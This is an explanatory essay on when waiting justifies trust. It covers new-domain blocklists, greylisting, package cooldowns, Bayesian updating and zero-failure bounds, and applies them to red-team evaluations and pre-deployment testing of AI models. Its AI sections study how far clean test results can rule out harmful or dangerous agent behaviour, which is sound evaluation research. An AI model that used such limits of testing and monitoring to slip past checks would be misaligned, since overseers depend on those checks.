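# Elapsed time as a trust signal in AI oversight and data curation

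## What waiting can show, and how age is measured

People often trust something more because time has passed without trouble. Mail filters are stricter with mail from new domain names, software teams wait before installing a new release, courts make special allowance for old documents, and AI developers have begun to hold new models back for a set time. The reasoning and the strength of the evidence differ from case to case.

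Suppose a mail filter receives a message from a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) registered yesterday, and has no record of either complaints about the domain or honest mail from it. Mail servers check lists of suspect senders before they accept a message, and the security organisation Spamhaus keeps one for new domains. According to Spamhaus' *DNS Blocklists (DNSBLs) for content filtering* (2022), each newly registered domain stays on the list for 24 hours, because legitimate organisations rarely use a domain immediately, while criminals register and discard hundreds a day. A filter that follows the list blocks the domain's messages during those 24 hours and then no longer has this reason to block them.

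Mail administrators want rules like this. Hendrickson, in *How to Block Zero Day Domain Spam*, asked fellow administrators how to refuse all mail from domains less than 24 or 48 hours old, after a flood of spam from domains registered early that morning. But the rule also blocks legitimate senders. A blogger at Spam Resource (2023), which covers email, set up a private mail service on a brand-new domain, sent a few test messages and ran into the Spamhaus block, despite knowing that new domains draw suspicion.

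A block of that kind delays an honest sender by a day. Whether it also gives the receiving servers any information depends on what else happens in those 24 hours. Every use of time as a trust signal raises the same question of when waiting adds information rather than just delay.

### Four ways in which time can justify trust

Elapsed time can support trust in an item for four separate reasons. Other people may find any faults, the true outcome may become known, short-lived attackers may be unable to wait that long, or the item may predate any reason to fake it. A waiting rule based on one of these reasons can fail where another would hold.

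Software packages show how waiting gives other people time to find faults. Programmers build on packages, pieces of code that other people publish and that a tool downloads automatically. One such tool for the JavaScript language, pnpm, by default refuses any package version less than 1,440 minutes (one day) old. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that people usually detect malicious code quickly, so a day's delay will most likely keep a bad version out. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.16*, the release note that introduced the setting, put the typical time from attack to removal at under an hour. But if nobody examines the package during the delay, the wait produces no evidence that it is safe. Even when people do examine it, how much a day without reported problems shows depends on how fast they find such faults when they exist.

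A bank loan is different because nobody has to look for the fault. A good loan and a bad one can look identical at signing, but five years later the bank knows whether the borrower has repaid. This is the best evidence available from waiting and usually the slowest to arrive, and the bank can get it only by making the loan. The bank learns nothing about repayment by holding the application for an extra week.

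Delay can also separate honest actors from dishonest ones without anyone examining what they send. The clearest example is greylisting, which *Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012) sets out as an internet standard. When an unfamiliar server tries to deliver mail, the receiving server returns a temporary failure code, meaning "try again later". Ordinary mail software queues the message and retries. Much spam software moves on to the next address instead, because spammers care far more about volume than about any single delivery. The receiving server records the first attempt and accepts a retry, in some versions only after the record has reached a minimum age, such as 30 minutes.

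Greylisting also gives others time to identify spammers. By the time a spammer does retry, its address may be on a blocklist. But the delay can also hold up or lose legitimate mail, because some legitimate mail software waits an hour or more before retrying and some never retries.

The economics of new domains are similar. Criminals buy them by the hundred or the thousand and discard each one once a security company has flagged it (Miller, 2023, *Best practice for owners of a newly registered domain*). An old domain that has stayed with one owner shows at least that somebody kept paying the annual renewal fee. The fee is modest, so this argument is much weaker against a patient attacker, who can keep paying it while behaving well or doing nothing until the domain is trusted.

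The last of the four comes from the law of evidence. American courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements that a party offers to prove what they assert, but one exception covers "ancient documents". The committee notes in the U.S. Code (2013) justify the exception partly because a document's age gives assurance that it was written before the present dispute. They cite a ruling that admitted a 58-year-old newspaper story, whose writer could hardly have slanted it to suit a lawsuit so far in the future.

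The order of two events matters much more here than the number of years between them. The Supreme Court held in Tome v. United States (1995), as the Justice Department's brief in *Prieto v. United States* recounts, that a witness's earlier consistent statement can rebut a charge of fabrication only if the witness made it before the motive to fabricate arose. Defence counsel in Prieto accordingly argued that the witness already had a motive when he spoke. On this reasoning, a statement made even one day before the motive arose is admissible for this purpose, but no amount of elapsed time can qualify one made afterward.

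A document written before anyone had a motive to lie may still be wrong. In *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2016) called the rationale for the exception for documents at least 20 years old questionable, since a document does not "magically become reliable" on the day it turns 20. The committee feared that masses of unreliable electronic records would soon reach that age. It proposed to replace the rolling 20-year requirement, which any document eventually meets if someone keeps it long enough, with a fixed cut-off, so that only documents from before January 1, 1998 would qualify.

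### Age, holding period and outcome delay

Three of the time spans discussed so far are easy to confuse. Age is the time since somebody first recorded a name, account, document or model. It has already accumulated when the decision comes, so the person deciding doesn't have to wait for it. A holding period is a set time that something must wait before anyone uses or trusts it, and that wait always burdens someone. Outcome delay is the time between an action and the result that shows whether the action was good.

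A rule can use one of these to set another. pnpm checks a package version's age and delays only recent ones, so a version from last month installs immediately. Greylisting counts from the sender's first contact with a particular server, so a domain that has sent legitimate mail elsewhere for twenty years still has to wait if it has never contacted that server.

A holding period can give other people time to find a fault, and it can make a hurried attacker give up. It cannot make an item older than a motive that already exists. Text written this morning will always be newer than last week's quarrel, however long it is held. A holding period also doesn't help reveal an outcome that depends on acting, as with the bank's extra week. That outcome can begin to develop only when the holding period ends, unless someone else has acted in the meantime and the result is visible.

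A wait is informative only if something happens during it that tends to go differently for a bad item than for a good one. For example, a researcher scans the package, a borrower misses a payment, or a spam program fails to retry. A week without incident is evidence that an item is good only if such a week is less likely for a bad item than for a good one. If it is equally likely for both, the wait only adds delay.

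### Who writes the date

All of this assumes that somebody knows how old the item is. Several ways of measuring age are in common use, and most have the advantage that the person who wants to look old does not write the date.

| Clock | Who writes it | What the item's owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration date | The registry that runs the ending, such as .com | Cannot backdate it; can buy an old domain |
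| Date first seen in internet traffic | Each company that watches traffic | Cannot edit the log; can start the clock early with harmless traffic |
| Account creation date | The platform, at sign-up | Cannot backdate it; can buy or steal an old account |
| Package publication time | The package registry, on upload | Cannot backdate it; each new version starts from zero |
| Archive date | The archive, when it saves a copy | Cannot backdate the copy; can change the live page afterwards |
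| Date inside the item itself, such as an email's date line or an article's byline | The author or the author's software | Can write any date |

A domain's registration date is hard to forge because the registry sets it, with no input from the buyer or the registrar. The buyer purchases the domain from a registrar, which sends a "create" command to the registry, the organization that keeps the master record of domains with a given ending, such as .com. *EPP Domain Name Mapping* (Hollenbeck, 2009) specifies a protocol in which that command carries the name, the length of the registration, contacts and a password, but no creation date. The registry supplies the date in its reply.

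The creation date is accurate, then, but it applies to the domain name, and even an old name may have been sold to a new owner last week. *RDAP JSON Responses* (2021), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard for public lookups, has separate events for a first registration, a new registration after removal and a transfer from one registrar to another. It has no event for a sale to a new owner. A sale within one registrar might show up only as "last changed", an entry that would also cover a new phone number. Some filters use a clock reset, which means counting age from zero again after a change of owner, content, code or behaviour. DNSFilter's *Risks and dangers of new domains*, a vendor's blog post, puts recently transferred domains in the same "new" category as recently registered ones.

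The date first seen in traffic comes from the observer's own logs. According to Spamhaus' *Available Zones*, the codes that Spamhaus returns to a mail server show how many hours ago a domain was "first seen", from under two to 24. This date can be much later than the registration date. DNSFilter found that domains appeared in a feed just over ten days after registration on average, and some took much longer. The lag can be useful because an attacker could register a thousand names, leave them idle for months and then start sending from them when their registration dates look old enough to trust. Branagh (2016) notes in *Newly registered domains* that the Spamhaus list also includes domains that had been dormant, so those names would still be blocked for 24 hours when they became active.

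Filters differ in how they measure age and what threshold they set. An example rule in a Cisco manual for mail appliances tests whether the sender's domain is less than five days old. Miller reports that most threat-intelligence companies flag a new domain for about 30 days. Sophos' *New domain/sender* offers separate protections for recently registered domains and for senders who are new to the recipient. These can easily give different results. A colleague with an old domain may be new to the recipient, for example, and the recipient may already have received two emails from a week-old domain.

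Records of past contact also go out of date. Kucherawy and Crocker describe the trade-off for greylisting. If a server deletes its records of known senders too soon, well-behaved senders have to wait repeatedly. If it keeps them too long, it still treats a spammer starting a new campaign as a known sender. And when an honest organisation renumbers its network, servers immediately treat it as an unknown sender.

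An archived copy proves that a text existed by a certain day, but the text may be much older. *dendro lowbackground*, an undated dataset of research-paper texts on the sharing site Hugging Face, gives each text a date by which it certainly existed and a count of the independent organisations that can vouch for that date. One survey paper is listed as existing by February 28, 2019, although its identifier places it in November 2017. This error is on the safe side, because it makes the paper look younger than it is. The dates are less secure when only one organisation vouches for them, and those entries carry a warning that compromising that organisation would be enough to change the date.

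Copying or editing a document can make its age unclear, and the Advisory Committee takes a sensible approach to this for court documents. A 1995 paper scanned decades later still counts as a 1995 paper, because the scan doesn't change its content. However, statements added after the cut-off date don't count as being as old as the rest of the page.

### Where time enters the making of an AI model

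A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first set those numbers by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, called the training data. Much of it comes from public web pages, which almost anyone can write. Like a mail filter, but on a larger scale, developers must therefore decide which pages to let in and whether a page's age should count in its favour. A page that an archive saved before anybody trained models on web text has some of the advantage of an ancient document, because its author could not have been trying to corrupt a model.

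After that stage, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or takes an action, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, developers call this human feedback. Because people cannot score every attempt, developers often train a second model to predict those ratings. Raters tend to judge advice soon after reading it. If the advice concerns a job or an investment whose result is months away, the score reflects how good the advice looked at the time.

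Deployment means putting a model to real use, whether by a company's own staff or by the public. Testers can try only the situations they think of, and real users bring many more. A holding period before deployment has the same problem as the bank's extra week. If a model sits untouched on a server for a month, nobody understands it any better, because its faults have had no chance to appear. A month of hard testing might reveal a good deal. The quantity that matters is exposure, the number of occasions on which a fault could have shown itself.

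## How much an incident-free period proves, and how long to wait

How strongly a week without flags suggests that an item is good depends on how quickly people flag bad items and how often they flag good ones by mistake.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new software packages are malicious. Researchers flag 80% of the malicious ones within a week and never flag a harmless one. After a week, 20 malicious packages and 900 harmless ones remain unflagged. A package chosen at random from these 920 has about a 2.2% chance of being malicious, compared with 10% at the start.

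The same calculation works for any kind of item. Let p be the starting share of bad items, B(t) the share of bad items that nobody has flagged by time t, and G(t) the share of good items that nobody has flagged by then. The chance that an unflagged item is bad is

p·B(t) / (p·B(t) + (1 − p)·G(t))

The numerator is the share of items that are bad and still unflagged, and the denominator is the share of all items still unflagged. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. The quiet period multiplies the odds that an item is bad by B(t)/G(t). In the example, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 45. The table shows how the answer changes with what happens during the week, always starting from 10%.

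| During the week | Bad items still unflagged | Good items still unflagged | Chance that an unflagged item is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers flag 80% of bad items and no good ones | 20% | 100% | 2.2% |
| The same, but half the attackers stay inactive | 60% | 100% | 6.3% |
| All attackers stay inactive, or nobody is looking | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Researchers flag 80% of bad items and 80% of good ones | 20% | 20% | 10% |
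| Researchers flag 10% of bad items and 20% of good ones | 90% | 80% | 11.1% |

The second row assumes that researchers can't recognise a malicious package until it does something, so a longer wait barely helps against the inactive half. Even if researchers eventually catch every active malicious package, 50 inactive ones remain among 950, so the chance that a given package is malicious never falls below 5.3%.

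In the last row, a quiet week makes an item slightly more suspicious. This could happen if honest newcomers often behave oddly and set off alarms, while careful attackers copy the habits of established senders. Waiting provides evidence of safety only when people find bad items faster than they wrongly flag good ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful behaviour. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure gives no information about whether the model is safe. How much a clean result shows therefore depends on the campaign's success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

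In practice B(t) is hard to measure, because nobody can count undiscovered bad items. Kaur recommends that testers try their method on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, and measure how often the method detects it. Kaur says almost no laboratory reports that rate. For packages, the equivalent would be to plant some malicious ones and count how many the researchers catch in a week.

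### The rule of three

Sometimes the only evidence is a run of trials without a failure. Suppose a surgeon has performed 100 operations of a new kind and no patient has died. The true death rate could still be above zero. If it is r, the chance of 100 operations without a death is (1 − r)^100, which falls to 5% when r is about 3%. A death rate above 3% would therefore make a record with no deaths unlikely.

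If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate r, which gives r ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some surgeons were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations.

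The rule applies directly to AI. Kaur calculates that 520 test prompts without a harmful answer put the rate of harmful answers below 0.57%, or about one in 174. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems trained by reinforcement learning, about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% takes about 60.

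*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that chance requires a starting belief, like the p in the updating formula.

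The rule also depends on assumptions that real testing often breaks. One is that trials are independent. Test prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many of them from a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 3.4 if they come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family. The 520 prompts then count as roughly 153, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

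The trials must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, though Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. But a clean result on one kind of prompt puts no limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two rates are linked.

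Finally, someone must notice each failure when it happens. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned move. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. A log that records only accidents would miss these needless stops.

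### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Because the bound is 3/n, making it ten times lower takes ten times as many clean trials. The number of trials needed is manageable for a failure rate of 1% but infeasible for the much lower rates that engineers demand of the most critical systems.

The best-known example is the requirement that catastrophic failures in civil airliners occur less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this figure as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They then ask how anyone could know that a piece of software meets the requirement.

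Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance of its running for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Testers would need to watch it run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

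An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can start from a more favourable belief, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on that belief. In another of their examples, the target is an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the testers can run the program for only a thousand. They can conclude that it meets the target only if they essentially believed so before the test began.

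Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of about 114 years to see the first failure.

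Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 it was 70 times, so each improvement was taking longer. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

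Other evidence, such as the developer's record on earlier projects, does little to make up the difference. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula that starts from ignorance and, after n successes in n attempts, puts the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A team whose last eight systems all met the target would have a 90% chance of meeting it again, far below the certainty required. Mathematical proofs of a program's correctness help more, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

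Littlewood and Strigini accept that some products turn out to be extraordinarily reliable, but argue that nobody can establish this in advance. They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software, and cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

Kaur finds a similar limit for AI tests of rare, catastrophic behaviour. Halving the odds that a model's harm rate is one in 100,000 rather than one in 200,000 takes almost 139,000 independent trials without harm. The eight public test suites in Kaur's comparison had at most 2,100 prompts.

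### Exposure and calendar time

The billion hours in the aviation requirement stand for a number of inputs. Butler and Finelli convert time to inputs with n = K·t, where K is the number of inputs a program receives per unit of time. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second has 36,000 chances to fail in an hour. A package that nobody downloads for a year has had no exposure in that time, even though it is a year older.

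This distinction sometimes makes testing much easier. If a program receives very few inputs in real life, testers can run through a long stretch of its working life quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time needed to find the next fault in a program that just met their one-in-a-billion requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. For a program that receives ten inputs a second, the answer is again 1.14 million years. For one input a day it is 1.32 years, and for one a month, 16 days. They warn that the shorter figures are optimistic, since slower systems usually need more time for each input and someone has to check every answer.

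The amount of exposure also depends on what counts as one trial. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by a car's safety monitor, not each camera reading that feeds into it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats each mile driven as a trial and acknowledges that this model is coarse. In red-teaming, Kaur considers a hundred prompts from one expert to be a single trial if the expert chooses each prompt in response to the last answer. Counting them as a hundred trials would make a clean result look far stronger than it is.

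Even an accurate count of clean trials can support very different claims about later use. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test of whether AI agents could complete a dangerous four-step task in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. The testers had started each agent ten times at the beginning of each step, and each agent had failed all forty times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make in the real world before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

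If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record covers at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its completed steps, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record covers only 10 attempts. Both figures are based on the assumption that an agent's chance of success is never higher in real use than in the prepared tests, and the tests provide no way to check this.

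The number of days in a holding period is a poor measure of the evidence gathered, partly because an agent running many copies could make ten attempts within minutes of its release. A developer could instead keep testing until new kinds of failure become rare. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop. After each test, the method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops when it seems low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound.

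Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, a randomly chosen session had about a 15% chance of containing a new kind of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%. Letting an automatic judge do most of the checking reduced the number of full checks to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The guarantee also requires that every real failure have some chance of a full check. Otherwise the judge could miss one kind of failure every time, however many sessions were run.

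### The best waiting time

Because waiting has a downside, aiming for certainty is a mistake even where certainty is possible. For example, a company can install a software update today or wait t days while other people use and inspect it. If the update is bad and the company installs it before anyone finds the fault, the company loses L. If the update is good, the company loses c for each day it waits.

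The simplest assumption is a constant detection rate h, so that a fault nobody has found yet is equally likely to come to light on any given day. The share of bad updates still undetected after t days is then exp(−ht). With h = 0.5 a day, faults last two days on average, and about 8% of them survive for five days. Assuming also that nobody flags good updates by mistake, the expected cost of waiting t days is

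p·L·exp(−ht) + (1 − p)·c·t

The first term is the remaining risk, which shrinks as the company waits, and the second is the cost of delay, which grows. The best time to stop is when a little more waiting would save exactly as much as it costs. That happens when p·h·L·exp(−ht) equals (1 − p)·c, and solving for t gives

t* = (1/h)·ln(p·h·L / ((1 − p)·c))

If the result is negative, the company should install the update immediately.

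Suppose 1% of updates are bad, h is 0.5 a day, a bad update costs $10,000 and delay costs $5 a day. The fraction inside the logarithm is 50/4.95, or about 10.1, and the best wait is about 4.6 days. Waiting that long reduces the expected cost from $100 to about $33, with $23 from delay and $10 from the remaining risk.

The 1% could come from the company's own experience. If its last 100 updates were all good, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for a developer's record gives a 1 in 102 chance that the next one is bad. A cautious manager might prefer the rule of three's upper limit of 3%, which would lengthen the wait to 6.9 days. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this, because upper limits chosen for safety can lead to worse decisions later. The formula for the wait already accounts for how bad a mistake would be, through L, so exaggerating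 p as well only delays good updates by two more days.

### Slow detection, very large losses and permanent harm

Slower detection calls for a longer wait up to a point, as the next table shows for the same company. Beyond that point, the best wait gets shorter again.

| Detection rate h, per day | Average time to detection | Best wait | Bad updates caught by then | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
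| 2 | half a day | 1.8 days | 98% | $12 |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 4.6 days | 90% | $33 |
| 0.25 | 4 days | 6.5 days | 80% | $52 |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 7.0 days | 50% | $84 |
| 0.06 | 17 days | 3.2 days | 18% | $98 |
| 0.04 | 25 days | none | 0% | $100 |

When detection takes more than about 20 days on average, a day of waiting catches so few bad updates that it isn't worth $5. That doesn't make the update any safer, and the company would do better to spend the money on inspecting it, which raises h. People have measured how long faults last in Wikipedia edits and software releases, so h doesn't have to be a guess.

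Patient attackers have a similar effect. If half of the bad updates do nothing until the company installs them, waiting can catch only the other half. The best wait drops from 4.6 days to 3.2, and the expected cost rises from $33 to about $76. Even that estimate is optimistic, because an attacker who knows the length of the wait can plan around it.

Larger losses justify longer waits, but the wait grows slowly. Because L appears inside a logarithm, each tenfold increase in the loss adds the same amount, 4.6 days in this example. A loss of $100,000 calls for 9.2 days and a loss of $1 billion for about 28. Kaur's figures for clean trials grow in the same way. When the harm rate in question is 1%, cutting the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten takes 458 trials, and cutting them by a factor of a hundred takes 915.

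That reassuring result assumes that every fault has the same detection rate, and the faults that surface once in 5,000 years are a reason to doubt that assumption. When the possible loss is large, the hardest faults to find matter far more than the average one. Suppose nobody will ever find 1% of the bad updates before they do damage. If each causes a loss of $1 billion, these alone leave an expected loss of $100,000 on each update the company installs, however long it waits.

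If the loss has no upper limit, the formula gives no finite answer. Li and colleagues note that any method based on sampling has the same problem, because an event too rare to appear in any feasible test can still account for most of the expected harm if its severity has no limit. The decision then has to rest on something other than a clean record, such as a limit on what the system can reach or damage.

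The best wait also depends on whether the harm stops once someone discovers it. Suppose a bad update costs the company $100 a day until someone finds the fault and the company removes the update. At h = 0.5 the average loss is only $200, and the best wait is zero. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded about $495 a day. In cases like this it makes sense to start using the item and watch it closely.

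Use also gives faults a chance to appear, which a holding period does not. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to introduce self-driving cars in stages, in which a small fleet keeps the early risk low and its safe operation justifies each expansion. This approach works less well for permanent harm, such as an update leaking a trade secret, than for harm that can be undone, such as the deletion of a backed-up file. If a single failure can cause the whole loss, detecting it afterward doesn't help, so the evidence has to come from tests in which a failure does no damage.

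## The age of domains, senders and accounts in spam and fraud

Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or card details, often with a copy of a real website. A criminal registers a domain, sets up a site or mail server on it and starts luring victims. At some point a security company may blocklist the domain, and the seller or the registry may remove it. The time each step takes determines what a waiting rule can catch.

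### From registration to removal

Setting up a domain takes very little time. In *DarkDNS*, Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) monitored the public logs of web certificates, which sites need for browsers to connect to them securely. About 42% of the new domains they tracked had a certificate before the next daily list of registered names came out. They detected half of these within 45 minutes of registration.

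Most of those domains must have been legitimate, since no estimate below puts the malicious share of new domains near 42%. This weakens Spamhaus' argument that legitimate owners rarely use a domain in its first 24 hours, but doesn't refute it. Hosting companies often obtain certificates automatically, and a domain with a certificate may not send mail for weeks.

Over three months, Sommese and colleagues confirmed 42,358 domains that were registered and deleted within a day, more than half of them within six hours. They think fraud is probably the reason for most of the deletions, since registrars delete names after a complaint or a bad payment. When blocklists flagged one of these domains, they usually did so after it had been deleted. A 24-hour block on all new domains would have stopped mail that a filter relying on those lists would have let through.

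Lim, Sommese and colleagues followed 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*. Domains that attackers had registered themselves reached a blocklist a median of 16.3 days after registration, but the median was 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service and 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. These figures are the domains' ages at detection, which can be much longer than the time taken to detect an attack, because a domain may sit idle for weeks before anyone attacks with it.

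Studies of how quickly malicious domains are removed seem to disagree. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed online for an average of 11.5 days after detection. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 61 minutes and found that reporting domains to the registrar didn't shorten it. But the consultancy Interisle (2026) found that only 7.2% of 76,892 blocklisted .loan domains had been removed before they were a year old, compared with 9% for .gift and 16% for .pink.

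Much of the conflict arises because the teams counted different domains. Nosyk and colleagues included only domains that reached a blocklist within 90 days of registration and that somebody then removed within a month. Their figure of 61 minutes therefore measures how fast registrars act when they do act. Interisle's percentages show how rarely registrars act in some parts of the market.

### How old malicious domains are

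Mashood and Nabeel (2026) conducted the largest recent study of domain age, *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*. They collected 1,520,050 domains from VirusTotal, which checks files and web addresses with many security scanners. They included a domain if at least five scanners flagged it as malicious and it first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026. They measured its age from registration to that first appearance.

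The domains that Mashood and Nabeel judged to be created by attackers had a median age of 60 days. About 7.4% appeared within a day of registration, 29.9% within a week and 90% within 403 days.

They classified 89.3% of all the domains as attacker-created and the rest as hijacked from legitimate owners, almost entirely by age. A domain counted as hijacked if it was among the 500,000 most popular sites or was at least three years old, and as attacker-created otherwise. Of the 162,129 domains counted as hijacked, 157,707 qualified by age alone. This rule would therefore misclassify a bakery's hacked two-year-old website as attacker-created, and a domain that a criminal registered four years ago as hijacked. Domains without a registration date also counted as attacker-created unless they were popular.

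The finding that attackers use young domains is partly true by definition, because the study left out domains aged three years or more. If all 159,291 of those domains had belonged to attackers, the share appearing within a week would fall only from 29.9% to 26.3%, but the age by which 90% had appeared would rise from 403 days to more than three years. The study is good evidence that many attack domains are very young, but it can't be used to estimate how many are old.

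Lim and colleagues avoided this circularity by sorting domains without using age. They looked for brand names, misspelled brand names, random-looking strings and bulk registrations, and classed 66.1% of their phishing domains as attacker-registered. Those domains were still younger at detection, with a median age of 16.3 days against 86 for the rest. The rest were supposed to be hacked legitimate sites, but 86 days is suspiciously young for those. They probably include attackers' domains with ordinary-looking names, in which case 66.1% is too low. Strutt and Piscitello (2026), in *Phishing Landscape 2026*, put the share at about three quarters in recent years. Both figures cover only phishing, so they don't directly contradict or support the 89.3%.

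### How many new domains are malicious

Malicious domains tend to be new, but how a mail filter should treat a new domain also depends on how many new domains are legitimate.

Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) estimates that malicious actors bought between 10% and 20% of the generic domains created in 2025. Generic domains have endings such as .com and .shop, not country endings such as .uk. The lower figure is a count of domains on blocklists, which by May 18, 2026 included 8.5 million of the almost 85 million domains created in 2025.

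The upper figure also includes domains that blocklists add late or miss altogether. Some criminals leave domains unused for months so that filters will trust them more. Based on the previous year's pattern, Interisle expects blocklists to add another 2% of the 2025 domains by the end of 2026, bringing the total to 10.1 million. Researchers at ICANN, the body that oversees the domain name system, found that for every three listed domains, about two unlisted ones were registered in the same batches. Adding two thirds to the 10.1 million gives 16.8 million, or 20%.

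The estimate of 20%, which relies on a correction of two thirds, is uncertain but not obviously inflated, at least if a blocklist entry is a fair sign of malice. When Interisle searched three domain endings for unlisted relatives of blocklisted domains, it found between 38% and 63% more, rates that would put the total at 16% to 19%. But the FBI published a list of more than 332,000 domains that it had tied to one criminal hosting network, and only 56.6% of them ever reached the blocklists that Interisle monitors, which implies a correction larger than two thirds.

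CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, by the head of an internet industry group, criticizes that assumption, pointing out that Interisle counts blocklist entries that give no specific type of abuse. It argues that moderate suspicion is enough to justify a mail filter's block, which is easy to reverse, but not a domain's suspension, which takes down every website and mailbox attached to it. Some estimates are higher than Interisle's. According to Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes* (2026), the data company WhoisXML API generally puts the malicious share of new registrations at about a quarter.

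Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Updates* (2026) counted 57.1 million new domains from April to September 2026, up 21.8% on the previous six months. Its listings of malicious and suspicious domains rose 56.6% to 3.37 million, with a record 1.15 million in September. Some of the listed domains are older, so dividing the second total by the first would not give the malicious share of new domains.

### What an uneventful start shows

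The next table applies the updating formula from the previous section to Interisle's estimates and the ages from VirusTotal. It gives the chance that a domain is malicious if nobody has flagged it by a given age. One column uses the count of 10% and assumes that blocklists eventually catch every malicious domain. The other uses the projection of 20% and assumes that two fifths of malicious domains never reach a blocklist, as Interisle's arithmetic implies.

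| Age of the domain | Attackers' domains detected by then | Chance an unflagged domain is malicious, starting from 10% | Same, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 day | 7.4% | 9.3% | 19.3% |
| 1 week | 29.9% | 7.2% | 17.0% |
| 60 days | 50% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

The figures are rough, because they apply one study's detection times to another study's domains and assume that nobody flags honest domains by mistake. But they still show that a day without a flag is almost worthless as evidence that a domain is honest. Any benefit of a 24-hour block therefore comes from stopping attacks during those hours and inconveniencing criminals who want to use a domain immediately.

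The detection rate also falls with age. About 7.4% of the attackers' domains appeared on VirusTotal on the first day, but between the end of the first week and day 60, only about 0.6% of those not yet listed appeared each day. The simple waiting formula assumes a constant rate, so it would be unreliable here. Part of the fall may come from idle domains, which contain nothing for scanners to detect.

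Blocklisting can take months in extreme cases. In November and December 2025, a Japanese registrar registered more than a million domain names ending in .bond, nearly all of them generated by a program, for about 75 cents each. According to Interisle, blocklists began adding them in larger numbers only in late March 2026.

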